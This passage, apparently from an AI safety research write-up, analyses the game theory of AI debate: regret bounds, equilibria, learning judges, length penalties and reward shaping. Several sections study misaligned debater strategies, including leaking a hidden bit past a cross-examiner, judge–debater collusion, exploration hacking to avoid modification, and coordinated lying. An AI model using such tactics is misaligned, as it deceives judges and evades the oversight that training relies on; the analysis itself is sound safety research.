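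With three levels of this kind, a false claim loses a single debate with probability at least (¼)³ = 1/64, even if the critic doesn't know which subclaim is false. About 190 debates on the same claim expose it with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything instead would take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters here, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does, and this guarantee holds for each question. It still assumes that the human judges the final subclaims correctly, and that the proposer can find an argument with low sensitivity and answer all its subclaims. A proof in which each of 30 lines must be right has a sensitivity of 30, because one wrong line invalidates it. Li and colleagues prove that if a protocol can only put questions to the human judge, the number of judgments must grow in proportion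 to ρ raised to the depth of the argument.

A guarantee of this type combines well with the regret conditions. Suppose that an honest proposer always wins, and that a critic that follows the rules catches a false answer with probability at least c. Let λ be the share of questions that the proposer answers falsely, R its average reward, and α and β the average regrets of the proposer and the critic. Honest answers would have earned the proposer 1, so

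R ≥ 1 − α.

A critic that followed the rules would have held the proposer to at most 1 − λc, so

R ≤ 1 − λc + β.

Together these give

λ ≤ (α + β)/c.

With regrets of 0.02 and 0.03 and c = 0.95, the proposer answers at most 5.3% of questions falsely, no matter how the debaters coordinate. With only one debate per question, c may be as low as 1/64, which raises the bound to 320% and so rules out nothing.

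Even when correct answers win, a debater chooses which true things to mention and how to phrase them. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debater that uses this freedom for a hidden aim. It might argue correctly that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In their formal model, a prover reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and a cross-examiner may challenge any report. The prover shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden bit it wants to pass on.

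If the shift is small enough, the prover wins about as often as the computation itself would accept. In the least sensitive case covered, the shift can be at most 1/2400. Yet the leaked information grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, so at that limit the transcript can reveal much of the hidden bit after about six million steps (up to a constant factor). The analysis assumes that the steps are truly random, with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. It covers what the prover can get away with against a fixed, honest cross-examiner, so it isn't a result about equilibrium. But a debater that loses almost no judge reward by making this shift has almost no regret, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to stop.

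Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the cross-examiner also challenge a drift that persists over many steps. An unbiased prover still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while a prover whose bias exceeds the new, lower limit wins less than 1% of the time. Checking for drift over a longer window catches smaller biases but gives the verifier more work.

### The average policy and the final one

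The theorem concerns a debater's average play over the whole of training, while developers normally deploy the final version. *Matching pennies* shows how different these can be. In a debate version, the proposer hides a weak step in part 1 or part 2 of a proof, and the critic has time to check only one part. The critic wins if it checks the part with the weak step, and otherwise the proposer wins. Each debater's only minimax strategy is to choose each part half the time, and the value of the game is 0.5. Suppose that at each update, both debaters switch to the best reply to their opponent's previous version.

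| Update | Proposer hides the weak step in | Critic checks | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | part 1 | part 1 | 0 |
| 2 | part 2 | part 1 | 1 |
| 3 | part 2 | part 2 | 0 |
| 4 | part 1 | part 2 | 1 |

Update 5 is the same as update 1, so the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle the proposer averages 0.5, and no fixed choice would have earned either debater more. The four combinations occur equally often, and *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) notes that this distribution is the only CCE of matching pennies. The record therefore fully meets the theorem's condition. But whichever version of the proposer the developer saves last, it hides the weak step in the same place in every debate. A critic that has learned the place wins every time, so the saved proposer can guarantee itself only 0, rather than 0.5.

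Smaller updates don't solve the problem. Let the proposer choose part 1 with probability ½ + u, and let the critic check part 1 with probability ½ + v. The proposer's average reward is then ½ − 2uv. If both debaters follow the gradient of their own reward with step size s, then

u becomes u − 2sv, and v becomes v + 2su.

The squared distance from the minimax pair was u² + v². After the update it is

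(u − 2sv)² + (v + 2su)² = (1 + 4s²)(u² + v²).

Each update therefore moves the debaters' policies further from the minimax pair, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. With s = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 1% per update and doubles in about 70 updates. The policies circle the minimax pair as they move away from it, so their average can stay close to it even though the latest policies don't.

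*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires more than good average play. Its argument needs final policies that neither debater could improve on by changing its weights. One test it mentions is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. In matching pennies, the final proposer would quickly fail this test, with its reward dropping from 0.5 to 0. In the sketch, developers also continue debate training during deployment, so users meet a series of versions and a guarantee about average play becomes relevant again. But that guarantee covers a long stretch of use, so it helps only where a few bad answers do little harm, which the sketch assumes.

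### A judge that learns

So far, the judge reward r has been a fixed function of what the debaters write. If developers train the judge alongside the debaters, it becomes a third player with its own reward, and the proof fails. The critic's expected reward from switching strategies then depends on the joint distribution of the proposer's and judge's play, which their separate marginals don't determine.

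In an invented example of what can go wrong, the proposer writes terse or detailed answers, and the judge ignores the critic and passes either only terse answers or only detailed ones. The proposer gets 1 if its answer passes and the critic gets 1 if it doesn't, so their rewards still add up to 1. The judge gets 1 for passing a terse answer, 0.5 for passing a detailed one and 0 for rejecting an answer. Suppose that half the time the proposer writes a terse answer and the judge passes only terse ones, and that the rest of the time the proposer writes a detailed answer and the judge passes only detailed ones.

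Every answer passes, whereas the proposer would get only 0.5 if it stuck to one style. The judge averages 0.75, and would get at most 0.5 if it stuck to one standard. The critic can't change anything, so this is a CCE. But if the proposer and the judge draw from their marginals independently, only half the answers pass, and the judge would do better by demanding terse answers every time. So the marginals don't form an equilibrium, and the proposer's perfect pass rate came entirely from coordination with the judge.

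Requiring all three rewards to add up to a constant wouldn't be enough in general, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who takes no actions and whose payoff cancels the other two. Cai and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds in zero-sum *polymatrix* games, where each pair of connected players plays a separate two-player game, each player's payoff is the sum over its own games, and all the payoffs add up to zero. The marginals of any CCE then form a Nash equilibrium, but they need not be minimax strategies, and a player can earn different amounts in different equilibria. In one three-player example, the same player gets 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in another.

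Debate with a learning judge doesn't fit this exception. In a polymatrix game, the effect of the judge's choice on the proposer's reward can't depend on what the critic does, but a judge is supposed to respond to the critic. In the earlier example, the flawed proof gets 0.9 if the critic stays silent and 0.2 if a judge hears about line 12 and takes it seriously. A judge that ignores critics would give it 0.9 either way. Switching between these judges therefore changes the proposer's reward by 0.7 if the critic points out line 12 and by nothing if it stays silent. The exception also requires the three players' rewards to have a constant total. The debaters' rewards already add up to 1, so the judge would have to get the same reward whatever it does, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

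A judge model could also misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes to rule this out with tests showing that the judge can't scheme this way, but leaves open whether this approach will work for sufficiently capable judges.

### Debaters that want something other than reward

The theorem assumes that each debater tries to maximize its reward. A capable model might care about something else, such as getting certain false answers accepted, and it might also want to keep training from changing it. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, includes the open question of how the debate game changes when a model knows that it is in training and wants to avoid modification.

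The worry is that both debaters might prefer deceiving the judge to anything the judge can award. Suppose the critic values the acceptance of a flawed proof v times as much as winning a debate outright. Its total payoff is then

1 − r + vr = 1 + (v − 1)r.

If v is greater than 1, the critic benefits from a higher r, just as the proposer does. The rewards the developer assigns still add up to 1, but the game the models are actually playing is no longer constant-sum.

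Even then, a critic that hides the flaw gives up the judge reward for exposing it. So evidence that the critic isn't forgoing any reward counts against this kind of collusion, whatever the critic's goals are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* takes this approach. It calls deliberate failure to try well-rewarded strategies *exploration hacking*, and asks for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up much reward in this way. The advantage is that nobody has to define scheming or work out a model's real goals.

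The sketch lists several ways to look for such evidence. Developers could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They could draw many samples from a trusted model and check whether the best one beats the trained debater's output. They could also create models that hold back and test which training methods overcome this. Other proposals use interpretability or the structure of the model's weights to predict whether training has stalled because the model failed to explore.

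A guarantee requires an upper bound on regret, but finding a better critique gives only a lower bound. If a trusted model finds no better critique, it may be too weak to spot the flaw. Training the critic further against a frozen proposer has a similar limitation, because a critic that avoided an objection in the first run can avoid it again.

No robust method exists yet. The sketch calls this a major gap in its argument and says a solution will probably need new techniques for looking inside the models. It also says exploration helps much less if the reward is poor, because a debater that explores thoroughly will also find ways to fool the judge.

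## Length penalties and other charges on a debater's own behaviour

So far the judge reward has been the only reward. Developers usually add penalties, most often to stop debaters from winning by length, as Kenton and colleagues do with their word limits. A penalty subtracted from the critic's reward is not added to the other debater's, so the two rewards no longer add up to 1. One step in the proof about marginals relies on that constant sum, so it fails as written. A small repair is enough for many penalties, but the theorem then applies to a different game, in which lying can increase a debater's reward.

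### Why a charge need not break the theorem

Suppose the proposer receives a bonus g(b) that depends only on the critic's strategy b. It might get 0.1 whenever the critic follows a plan of writing briefly. The proposer's CCE condition becomes

E[ u(a, b) ] + E[ g(b) ] ≥ E[ u(a′, b) ] + E[ g(b) ] for every fixed strategy a′.

When the proposer deviates, the critic carries on as before, so the proposer can't do anything to get more of the 0.1 bonus. The bonus is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, state this for games with any number of players, and note that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change the set of CCEs either. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, prove the same for Nash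 equilibria. They supplied a proof because they had found the result stated but not proved in earlier work.

Now let the proposer pay a charge c(a) set by its own strategy, and the critic a charge d(b) set by its own. The rewards are

r(a, b) − c(a) for the proposer and 1 − r(a, b) − d(b) for the critic,

and they add up to 1 − c(a) − d(b). A sum like this is *separable*, because it splits into a part set by one player's strategy and a part set by the other's. To repair the proof, credit each debater with what the other one pays:

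r(a, b) − c(a) + d(b) for the proposer and 1 − r(a, b) − d(b) + c(a) for the critic.

These add up to 1. Each credit depends only on the opponent's strategy, so it leaves each debater's regret unchanged, and the altered game has the same CCEs as the real one. The theorem applies to the altered game, so each debater's marginal is a minimax strategy there. The bounds for runs with some remaining regret also carry over. The credits are only a device for the proof and don't have to be added to the actual rewards.

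Debaters under separable charges therefore gain nothing by coordinating. In the altered game, the proposer's average reward equals the game's value whether the debaters coordinate or draw independently from their marginals. The average credits depend only on the marginals, so they don't change either, and each debater's average real reward stays the same.

Games that can be turned into zero-sum games in this way are the *strategically zero-sum games* of Moulin and Vial. Heyman and Gupta list other properties that these games inherit. One concerns *fictitious play*, a simple learning rule in which each player best responds to the opponent's past frequencies of play. It converges in strategically zero-sum games, as it does in zero-sum ones. In other games the frequencies may cycle forever, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*

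### A test that needs four match-ups

To check a charge, write S(a, b) for the sum of the two rewards. Take any two strategies a and a′ of the proposer and any two strategies b and b′ of the critic. The sum is separable exactly when

S(a, b) − S(a′, b) − S(a, b′) + S(a′, b′) = 0

for every such choice. In words, when the critic switches plans, the total must change by the same amount whichever plan the proposer uses.

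If S(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), each f and each g appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels. For the converse, fix one reference strategy a₀ for the proposer and one, b₀, for the critic. Putting them in place of a′ and b′ gives

S(a, b) = S(a, b₀) + [ S(a₀, b) − S(a₀, b₀) ],

which is a part set by a plus a part set by b. Heyman and Gupta use the same idea to check a whole payoff table at once: they rebuild it from one row and one column and see whether the result matches.

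The judge rewards cancel in S, leaving 1 minus the total charges. A developer can therefore run the test on the penalties alone, without calling the judge. It takes two saved versions of the proposer, two of the critic, and enough debates in each of the four pairings to average out the noise. One clear failure shows that the sum isn't separable. Passing on a few samples proves much less, because the debaters have far more strategies than anyone can try. (On ordinary payoff tables the full check is quick. Heyman and Gupta's algorithm handled games with 10,000 strategies per player in 3.6 seconds on average, on a desktop computer.)

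The test assumes that both debaters' judge rewards are on the same scale. Suppose a developer doubles the critic's reward to 2(1 − r). The sum is then 2 − r, which generally fails the test, although halving the critic's reward again would make the game constant-sum. Heyman and Gupta's condition allows for this: the sum has to be separable after multiplying one player's payoffs by some positive number. They give a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors in which the two payoffs add up to anything from 0 to 19. Twice the first player's payoff plus the second player's gives these totals:

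| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Paper | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Scissors | 8 | 26 | 10 |

The second row is the first row minus 6, and the third row is the second row plus 7. The weighted sum is separable, and the equilibrium is still to make each throw a third of the time.

If the payoffs narrowly fail the test, the marginals are still close to a Nash equilibrium of a constant-sum game. If the left side of the test never exceeds D in size, the formula with a₀ and b₀ puts the sum of the payoffs within D of a separable one. Splitting the leftover equally between the debaters puts each payoff within D/2 of a constant-sum game. By MacQueen and Wright's rule, payoffs within δ of a constant-sum game give a 4δ-Nash equilibrium, so the marginals form a 2D-Nash equilibrium of that game. For example, if D is 0.01, neither debater can gain more than 0.02 in the constant-sum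 game by switching from its marginal while the other keeps to its own.

### A charge that makes lying pay

If a penalty passes the test, the debaters can't gain by coordinating. They may still be dishonest, because the penalty can change the game's minimax strategies.

In this invented example, an honest proposer wins with probability 0.7 whether or not the critic challenges it. A dishonest proposer wins with probability 0.8 if the critic stays silent and 0.6 if the critic challenges. A challenge adds a round, which lowers each side's reward by p. The critic can't tell whether the answer is honest before challenging. The table lists the proposer's reward first, then the critic's.

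| | Critic stays silent | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer is honest | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 − p, 0.3 − p |
| Proposer is dishonest | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6 − p, 0.4 − p |

The rewards add up to 1 if there is no challenge and 1 − 2p if there is one, whatever the proposer does. The test gives 1 − 1 − (1 − 2p) + (1 − 2p) = 0, so the sum is separable.

Let q be the probability that the proposer lies. The critic earns

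0.3(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.3 − 0.1q if it stays silent, and

0.3(1 − q) + 0.4q − p = 0.3 + 0.1q − p if it challenges.

The critic does better by challenging when 0.2q exceeds p, that is, when q is above p/0.2. Let z be the probability of a challenge. The proposer earns 0.7 − pz by being honest and 0.8 − 0.2z − pz by lying, so lying is better when z is below ½. The proposer's share of the cost, pz, appears in both expressions, so it doesn't affect the proposer's choice, and only the critic's share affects behaviour.

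With p = 0, the critic loses nothing by challenging, and the proposer's only minimax strategy is to be honest. For p between 0 and 0.2, each debater has to keep the other indifferent, so the proposer lies with probability p/0.2 and the critic challenges half the time. Above 0.2, the critic would lose more by challenging than it could win, so it stays silent and the proposer always lies.

| Cost of a challenge, p | Share of answers that are lies | Critic challenges | Average judge reward of the proposer |
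|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | at least half the time | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 25% | half the time | 0.7 |
| 0.10 | 50% | half the time | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 75% | half the time | 0.7 |
| 0.30 | 100% | never | 0.8 |

A developer who tracks only the judge reward and the challenge rate would see no change while the share of dishonest answers rises from 25% to 75%. The judge approves honest and dishonest answers equally often in that range, so at p = 0.10 half of the approved answers are dishonest.

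This isn't collusion. To build the altered game, credit the proposer with 2p whenever the critic challenges, which brings the sum back to 1. The proposer's payoffs at p = 0.10 are then

| | Critic stays silent | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer is honest | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Proposer is dishonest | 0.8 | 0.7 |

This is a rescaled game of matching pennies with a value of 0.75, and in its only CCE the debaters choose independently. Nobody rewards the critic for its silence, either. At p = 0.30 it receives 0.2, less than the 0.3 it received when challenges carried no penalty and the proposer was honest.

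The harm to the developer becomes apparent when the proposer faces a different critic. A proposer that lies half the time wins 65% of debates against a critic that always challenges, such as a human auditor who isn't penalised for effort, whereas an honest proposer would still win 70%.

The effect of a charge p depends on its size relative to the stakes of a challenge. If a challenge lowers a dishonest proposer's chance of winning by k, the same calculation gives a lying rate of p/k, as long as a challenge doesn't affect honest answers and is enough to make lying unprofitable. With k = 0.2, keeping the lying rate below 5% requires a charge below 0.01. With k = 0.7, as for the division by zero in line 12, the charge only has to be below 0.035.

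A small bonus for challenging has the opposite effect. The critic then always does better by challenging, and the proposer's best reply is to be honest, so the only CCE is one where the proposer answers honestly and the critic challenges every time. This depends on the judge ignoring baseless challenges. If such challenges can sway the judge, the bonus rewards spurious objections.

Unlike in a true zero-sum game, the real rewards can differ between equilibria, even though the value of the altered game is fixed. At exactly p = 0.2, the proposer always lies, and the critic gets 0.2 whether it challenges or not. The proposer gets 0.8 if the critic stays silent and 0.4 if it challenges. The critic can therefore double the proposer's reward by staying silent, and its own reward gives it no reason to prefer either choice.

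### When one side's word count depends on the other's plan

A length penalty is calculated from a debater's own words, but it can depend on the opponent's strategy too. A strategy is a plan for replying to whatever the opponent writes, so the same strategy can produce ten words in one debate and four hundred in another. For example, a critic told to comment on every doubtful step will write more, and receive a larger penalty, when the proposer's proof has more doubtful steps.

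This problem doesn't arise for text that a debater writes before reading anything from its opponent. The proposer's opening answer depends only on the question and its own plan, so a penalty on the answer's length is separable. If both debaters write at the same time, the penalties on both are separable. Kenton and colleagues leave the opening solution unlimited and apply their penalties to critiques and rebuttals, which respond to earlier text.

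In this example, a proposer has a flawed proof and can write it plainly or tangle it up. The critic can write that it finds no material flaw or explain the flaw, which takes much longer if the proof is tangled. The table gives the number of words in the critique for each combination of choices.

| | Critic reports no flaw | Critic explains the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flawed proof | 10 | 60 |
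| Tangled flawed proof | 10 | 410 |

At a charge of 0.002 per word, paid by the critic, the reward sums are

| | Critic reports no flaw | Critic explains the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flawed proof | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Tangled flawed proof | 0.98 | 0.18 |

and the test gives 0.98 − 0.98 − 0.88 + 0.18 = −0.70. The sum is far from separable.

Suppose, as before, that the judge gives the flawed proof r = 0.9 if nobody objects and r = 0.2 if the critic explains the flaw. On the plain proof, the critic earns 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68 for explaining the flaw and 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 for reporting no flaw. On the tangled proof, explaining earns 0.8 − 0.82 = −0.02, so the critic reports no flaw. A proposer that expects this will tangle its proof and earn 0.9 instead of the 0.4 it would get for admitting that it had no proof. The charge was meant to discipline the critic, but the proposer can raise it by tangling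 the proof.

The critic loses by this, so it still isn't collusion, but the theorem no longer rules collusion out. Once the total depends on how the two plans interact, the debaters may be able to raise it by coordinating their plans, as they can with a shared bonus.

A reward change can fail the test and still leave the proposer honest. If the critic in the earlier game with challenge cost p could recognise a lie by reading the answer, it could challenge only lies. The reward sum would then be 1 when the proposer is honest and 1 − 2p when it lies. If the critic never challenged, the sum would always be 1. The test gives −2p, so the sum isn't separable. Yet for any p between 0 and 0.2, the proposer is honest in every CCE.

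The new plan never earns the critic less than any alternative, and it earns strictly more whenever the alternative would let a lie pass or challenge an honest answer. In a CCE the critic therefore challenges every lie and never challenges an honest answer. A lie then earns the proposer 0.6 − p. If the proposer switched to constant honesty, it would get at least 0.7 − p in those debates and still get 0.7 in the others, so in a CCE it never lies. The proposer could lie in the original game because the critic was charged before it knew whether there was anything to find.

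### Charges that nobody ends up paying

Many penalties apply only to behaviour that a debater can easily avoid, such as writing more than 150 words. For these penalties, a guarantee holds even without separability.

Let v be the proposer's value in the game with the judge reward alone. Suppose that each debater has a minimax strategy for that game that never incurs a charge, whatever the opponent writes. In any CCE, the proposer must do at least as well as with this strategy, so its average reward is at least v. The critic's is at least 1 − v for the same reason, so together they get at least 1. But the rewards add up to 1 minus the charges, so the charges must be zero. The proposer's average judge reward is then exactly v, the same as without the penalties.

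Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg use the same reasoning in an example about parking. Two drivers each choose between paying a fee c and parking illegally at the risk of a fine t. An inspector walks round a circular road with m parking spots and fines only the first offender found. To make paying the better choice whatever the other driver does, the fine must exceed m times the fee. But a fine of twice the fee is enough to make paying the only coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Each driver can limit their cost to c by paying the fee, and any other outcome costs the pair more in total, so at least one of them would do better to pay it.

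With average regrets α and β, the proposer gets at least v − α and the critic at least 1 − v − β, so the charges average at most α + β per debate. This gives developers something to look for in the training logs. If the regrets are 0.02 and 0.03 but the penalties average 0.08 per debate, then at least one debater has no minimax strategy that fits within the free allowance. In other words, the limit is too tight for the arguments that matter. (The regrets have to be upper bounds for this to work, and those are hard to get.)

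Format penalties generally pass this check. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, a debater that produces an invalid reasoning format has its whole reward replaced by −1. This replacement isn't separable, because it removes a judge reward that depended on both debaters. If the proposer's output is invalid, the two rewards sum to −1 + (1 − r) = −r. But a competent debater can always use the right format without weakening its argument, so no CCE contains invalid output.

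The tangled proof fails the check when the penalty is 0.002 per word, because the critic can't expose the flaw without being penalised. If the penalty started only after the first 450 words, the critic could expose the flaw without penalty, and tangling the proof would no longer help.

### Limits, fines and refunds

If the allowance can't be that large, a developer can change the form of the penalty. The table shows both debaters' rewards for the tangled proof under several rules, with the proposer's reward first in each cell.

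| Rule | Critic explains the flaw | Critic reports no flaw | Critic's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | explain |
| 0.002 per word | 0.2, −0.02 | 0.9, 0.08 | report no flaw |
| Strict limit of 100 words | impossible | 0.9, 0.1 | report no flaw |
| 0.002 per word, paid to the proposer | 1.02, −0.02 | 0.92, 0.08 | report no flaw |
| Potential-based version of the charge | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | explain |

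A *strict limit* is one that debaters always obey, for instance because the software cuts off anything beyond it. Nobody is penalised, so the rewards add up to 1 in every debate, and the theorem holds in full for the plans that remain. But the value may change, because taking plans away from one debater can only help the other. A limit of 100 words removes the only critique that would have exposed the tangled proof. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their own limits, which keep a critic from explaining subtle errors in depth. Limiting the length of the proof as well would make tangling harder.

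The developer could instead add each debater's charge to its opponent's reward. The rewards then add up to 1 however the word counts arise, so the theorem holds even where the test fails. If the charges are separable, this transfer changes nothing else, because it produces exactly the altered game from the proof. In the challenge example, if the critic's charge p goes to the proposer, the proposer still lies with probability p/0.2.

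Under the transfer, the debaters still can't profit together, but a debater whose plan affects its opponent's word count can now earn reward by making the opponent waste words. With the tangled proof, the proposer gets 1.02 when the critic explains the flaw, more than it would get from winning the debate. A proposer could also make ten vague claims that each need a 40-word answer, and collect 0.8 in fines while losing the argument.

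*Potential-based shaping* adds rewards during the debate in a way that cancels out by the end. The developer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, which in a debate is the transcript so far. Whenever the transcript moves from state s to state s′, a player receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the training algorithm gives to reward one step later. A debate is short, so take γ = 1. Over a debate that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

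[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends on the question, not on what the debaters do, so every pair of strategies gains or loses the same amount on average. The CCEs therefore stay the same, and the reward sum remains constant.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced the method for a single learner and showed that any other added reward for moving between states can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used the cancelling sum to prove that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game with several learners unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations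 for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this too, and also proved the converse, that any added reward that depends only on the states before and after a move but doesn't have this form changes the equilibria of some game. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game.

The guarantee is a drawback for controlling length, because it means potential-based shaping can't make debaters write less than they would with the judge reward alone. Suppose the critic's potential is −0.002 times the number of words it has written. Writing a 410-word critique then lowers its reward by 0.82, but the potential has to return to zero when the debate ends, which adds the 0.82 back. If a developer leaves out that last step, the result is an ordinary length penalty.

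Potential-based shaping can help debaters learn faster. A developer could use a running estimate of the proposer's chance of winning as the potential, so that a debater gets feedback after each turn instead of waiting for the verdict. Lu and colleagues explain that this would be a good choice because, if the potential equals a player's true equilibrium value in each state, the immediate reward alone is enough to compare actions. Nobody knows those values in advance, but the estimate may improve during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the equilibria stay fixed even if the potential changes, as long as the shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the players reached it.

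Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) tested this on a small game in which two learners could take a safe reward of 9 or try to coordinate, which earned them 10 if they matched and −10 if they mismatched. Without shaping, the learners ended up coordinating in 72% of runs. A potential that encouraged coordination raised this to 100%, and one that encouraged mismatches lowered it to 0%, with the learners settling on the safe reward instead. No potential made them settle on a mismatch, which isn't an equilibrium, but a plain bonus of 30 for reaching one did.

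In a constant-sum debate, potential-based reward shaping that does not change the set of equilibria could still steer the debaters towards an equilibrium where more debates end in a draw.

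## Rewards that both debaters can raise together

When a developer penalises debaters for their own behaviour, they can gain a reason to lie, but as long as the sum of their rewards is separable, they gain nothing extra by coordinating. A *joint term* is a bonus or penalty that depends on how the two debaters' plans fit together. It removes this safeguard because the pair can raise their total reward by coordinating their plans.

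### A penalty for confusing the judge

Developers might want to penalise both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively, or reward both when both propose a good solution. Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, thinks such rules would probably improve discussions between people, but expects them to stop debate from working as a safety method. In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but carries a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but doing so becomes counterproductive if confusion makes both debaters lose.

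Whether this is right depends on how well the debater was doing already. Suppose it wins with probability w if it stays silent, and with probability w + 0.05 if it objects and the judge follows the objection. A win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and a confused judge gives each debater d. Objecting earns

0.9(w + 0.05) + 0.1d,

which is more than w exactly when d > w − 0.45.

| What each debater gets if the judge is confused | The debater objects if its chance of winning was |
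|---|---|
| 0.5 (a draw) | below 95% |
| 0 (both lose) | below 45% |
| −0.25 | below 20% |
| −0.5 | never |

Kovařík's example therefore works between evenly matched debaters, but only narrowly. If both lose when the judge is confused, a debater earns 0.495 by objecting and 0.5 by staying silent. The opponent would lose much more from an objection, which would cut its reward from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 and the pair's total from 1 to 0.9.

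We most need to hear from a critic that is losing to a flawed answer, and a mild penalty leaves that critic with an incentive to speak. A penalty of 0.5 silences even a critic that is certain to lose. The debaters don't need to coordinate, because each does better by staying silent regardless of any agreement between them.

Kovařík argues that any departure from fully adversarial rewards makes debaters weigh exposing a flaw against preserving the total reward they share. Kovařík suggests judging a proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and being wary if the change would give them a conflict of interest.

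### Lying in step

A joint reward term can support dishonest play even when honesty always earns a debater more. In this invented example, two debaters choose at the same time whether to be honest or dishonest and whether to write in technical or plain language. If only one of them is honest, the judge gives that debater 0.5 + η and the other 0.5 − η. Otherwise each gets 0.5. The developer wants transcripts that are easy to follow, so each debater also gets a bonus γ whenever both use the same kind of language.

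Honesty is *strictly dominant* here. Whatever the opponent does, a dishonest debater would earn η more by being honest in the same language.

Now suppose that both debaters are always dishonest, and that they switch languages in step: half the time both write technically, and half the time both write plainly. Each earns 0.5 + γ. A debater that leaves this arrangement for a fixed strategy does best by being honest in one language throughout. It gains η from the judge but matches its opponent's language only half the time, so it earns

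0.5 + η + γ/2.

The arrangement is therefore a CCE whenever γ is at least 2η. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, each debater earns 0.80 by following the arrangement and at most 0.75 by deviating from it.

A debater would gain the most by continuing to follow the arranged language while being honest, which would earn 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9. The CCE condition doesn't test this change because it only tests switches to a fixed strategy, and here the language varies with the arrangement. A debater that ignores the arrangement loses the information it needs to match its opponent, and this loss outweighs the gain from honesty.

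The theorem about marginals fails here. Under its marginal, each debater lies every time, which guarantees a judge reward of only 0.4, while honesty would guarantee 0.5.

With a smaller bonus, the debaters can still lie some of the time. Let them keep their languages in step throughout, but lie only in a share q of debates, both in the same ones. Going along still earns 0.5 + γ. Constant honesty in one language earns 0.5 + ηq + γ/2, so the arrangement is a CCE as long as

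q ≤ γ/(2η).

With γ = 0.05, they can lie in a quarter of their debates.

Constant lying is easier to sustain when the debaters have more styles to rotate through. With n styles, a debater that deviates matches its opponent's style only one time in n, so constant lying is a CCE when γ(1 − 1/n) ≥ η. For η = 0.1, the bonus γ must be at least 0.2 with two styles but only about 0.101 with a hundred, and natural language offers far more than a hundred styles.

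Lying adds nothing to the debaters' rewards in this example, since two honest debaters who match their languages also earn 0.8 each. The bonus rewards coordination, and debaters in a CCE can coordinate while lying.

If the critic reads the proposer's text before writing, it can follow a fixed plan of being honest and copying the proposer's language. This plan earns the critic the most it can get whatever the proposer does, so the critic must be honest in every CCE, but the proposer can still lie. Suppose the critic can recognise a lie, and copies the proposer's language after a dishonest answer but uses the other language after an honest one. The proposer then earns 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 by lying and 0.5 by being honest, so it lies. The critic earns 0.9, the highest reward in the game. This is even a Nash equilibrium, because the proposer never gives an honest answer and the critic therefore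 loses nothing by threatening to withhold the bonus. If the proposer were occasionally honest, the critic would lose 0.3 each time it carried out the threat, and training would tend to gradually weaken the threat.

### What learners would find

The arrangement in which both debaters coordinate their lies is not a correlated equilibrium. A recommendation of "dishonest, technical" implies that the opponent will write technically too, so the debater can raise its reward from 0.8 to 0.9 by being honest in technical language. For the same reason, no correlated equilibrium recommends a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, notes this difference between correlated equilibria and CCEs, and gives a small game with a CCE that recommends a strictly dominated strategy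 a quarter of the time.

Low regret alone doesn't prevent such outcomes. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct no-regret algorithms that converge to CCEs made up entirely of strictly dominated strategies. In a simple version for the two-language game, each debater lies in technical language in odd rounds and in plain language in even rounds. If its total regret ever exceeds 1, it switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm, which keeps its regret low against any opponent. But when both debaters use this rule, their total regrets never exceed 0.1, so neither switches, and both lie forever.

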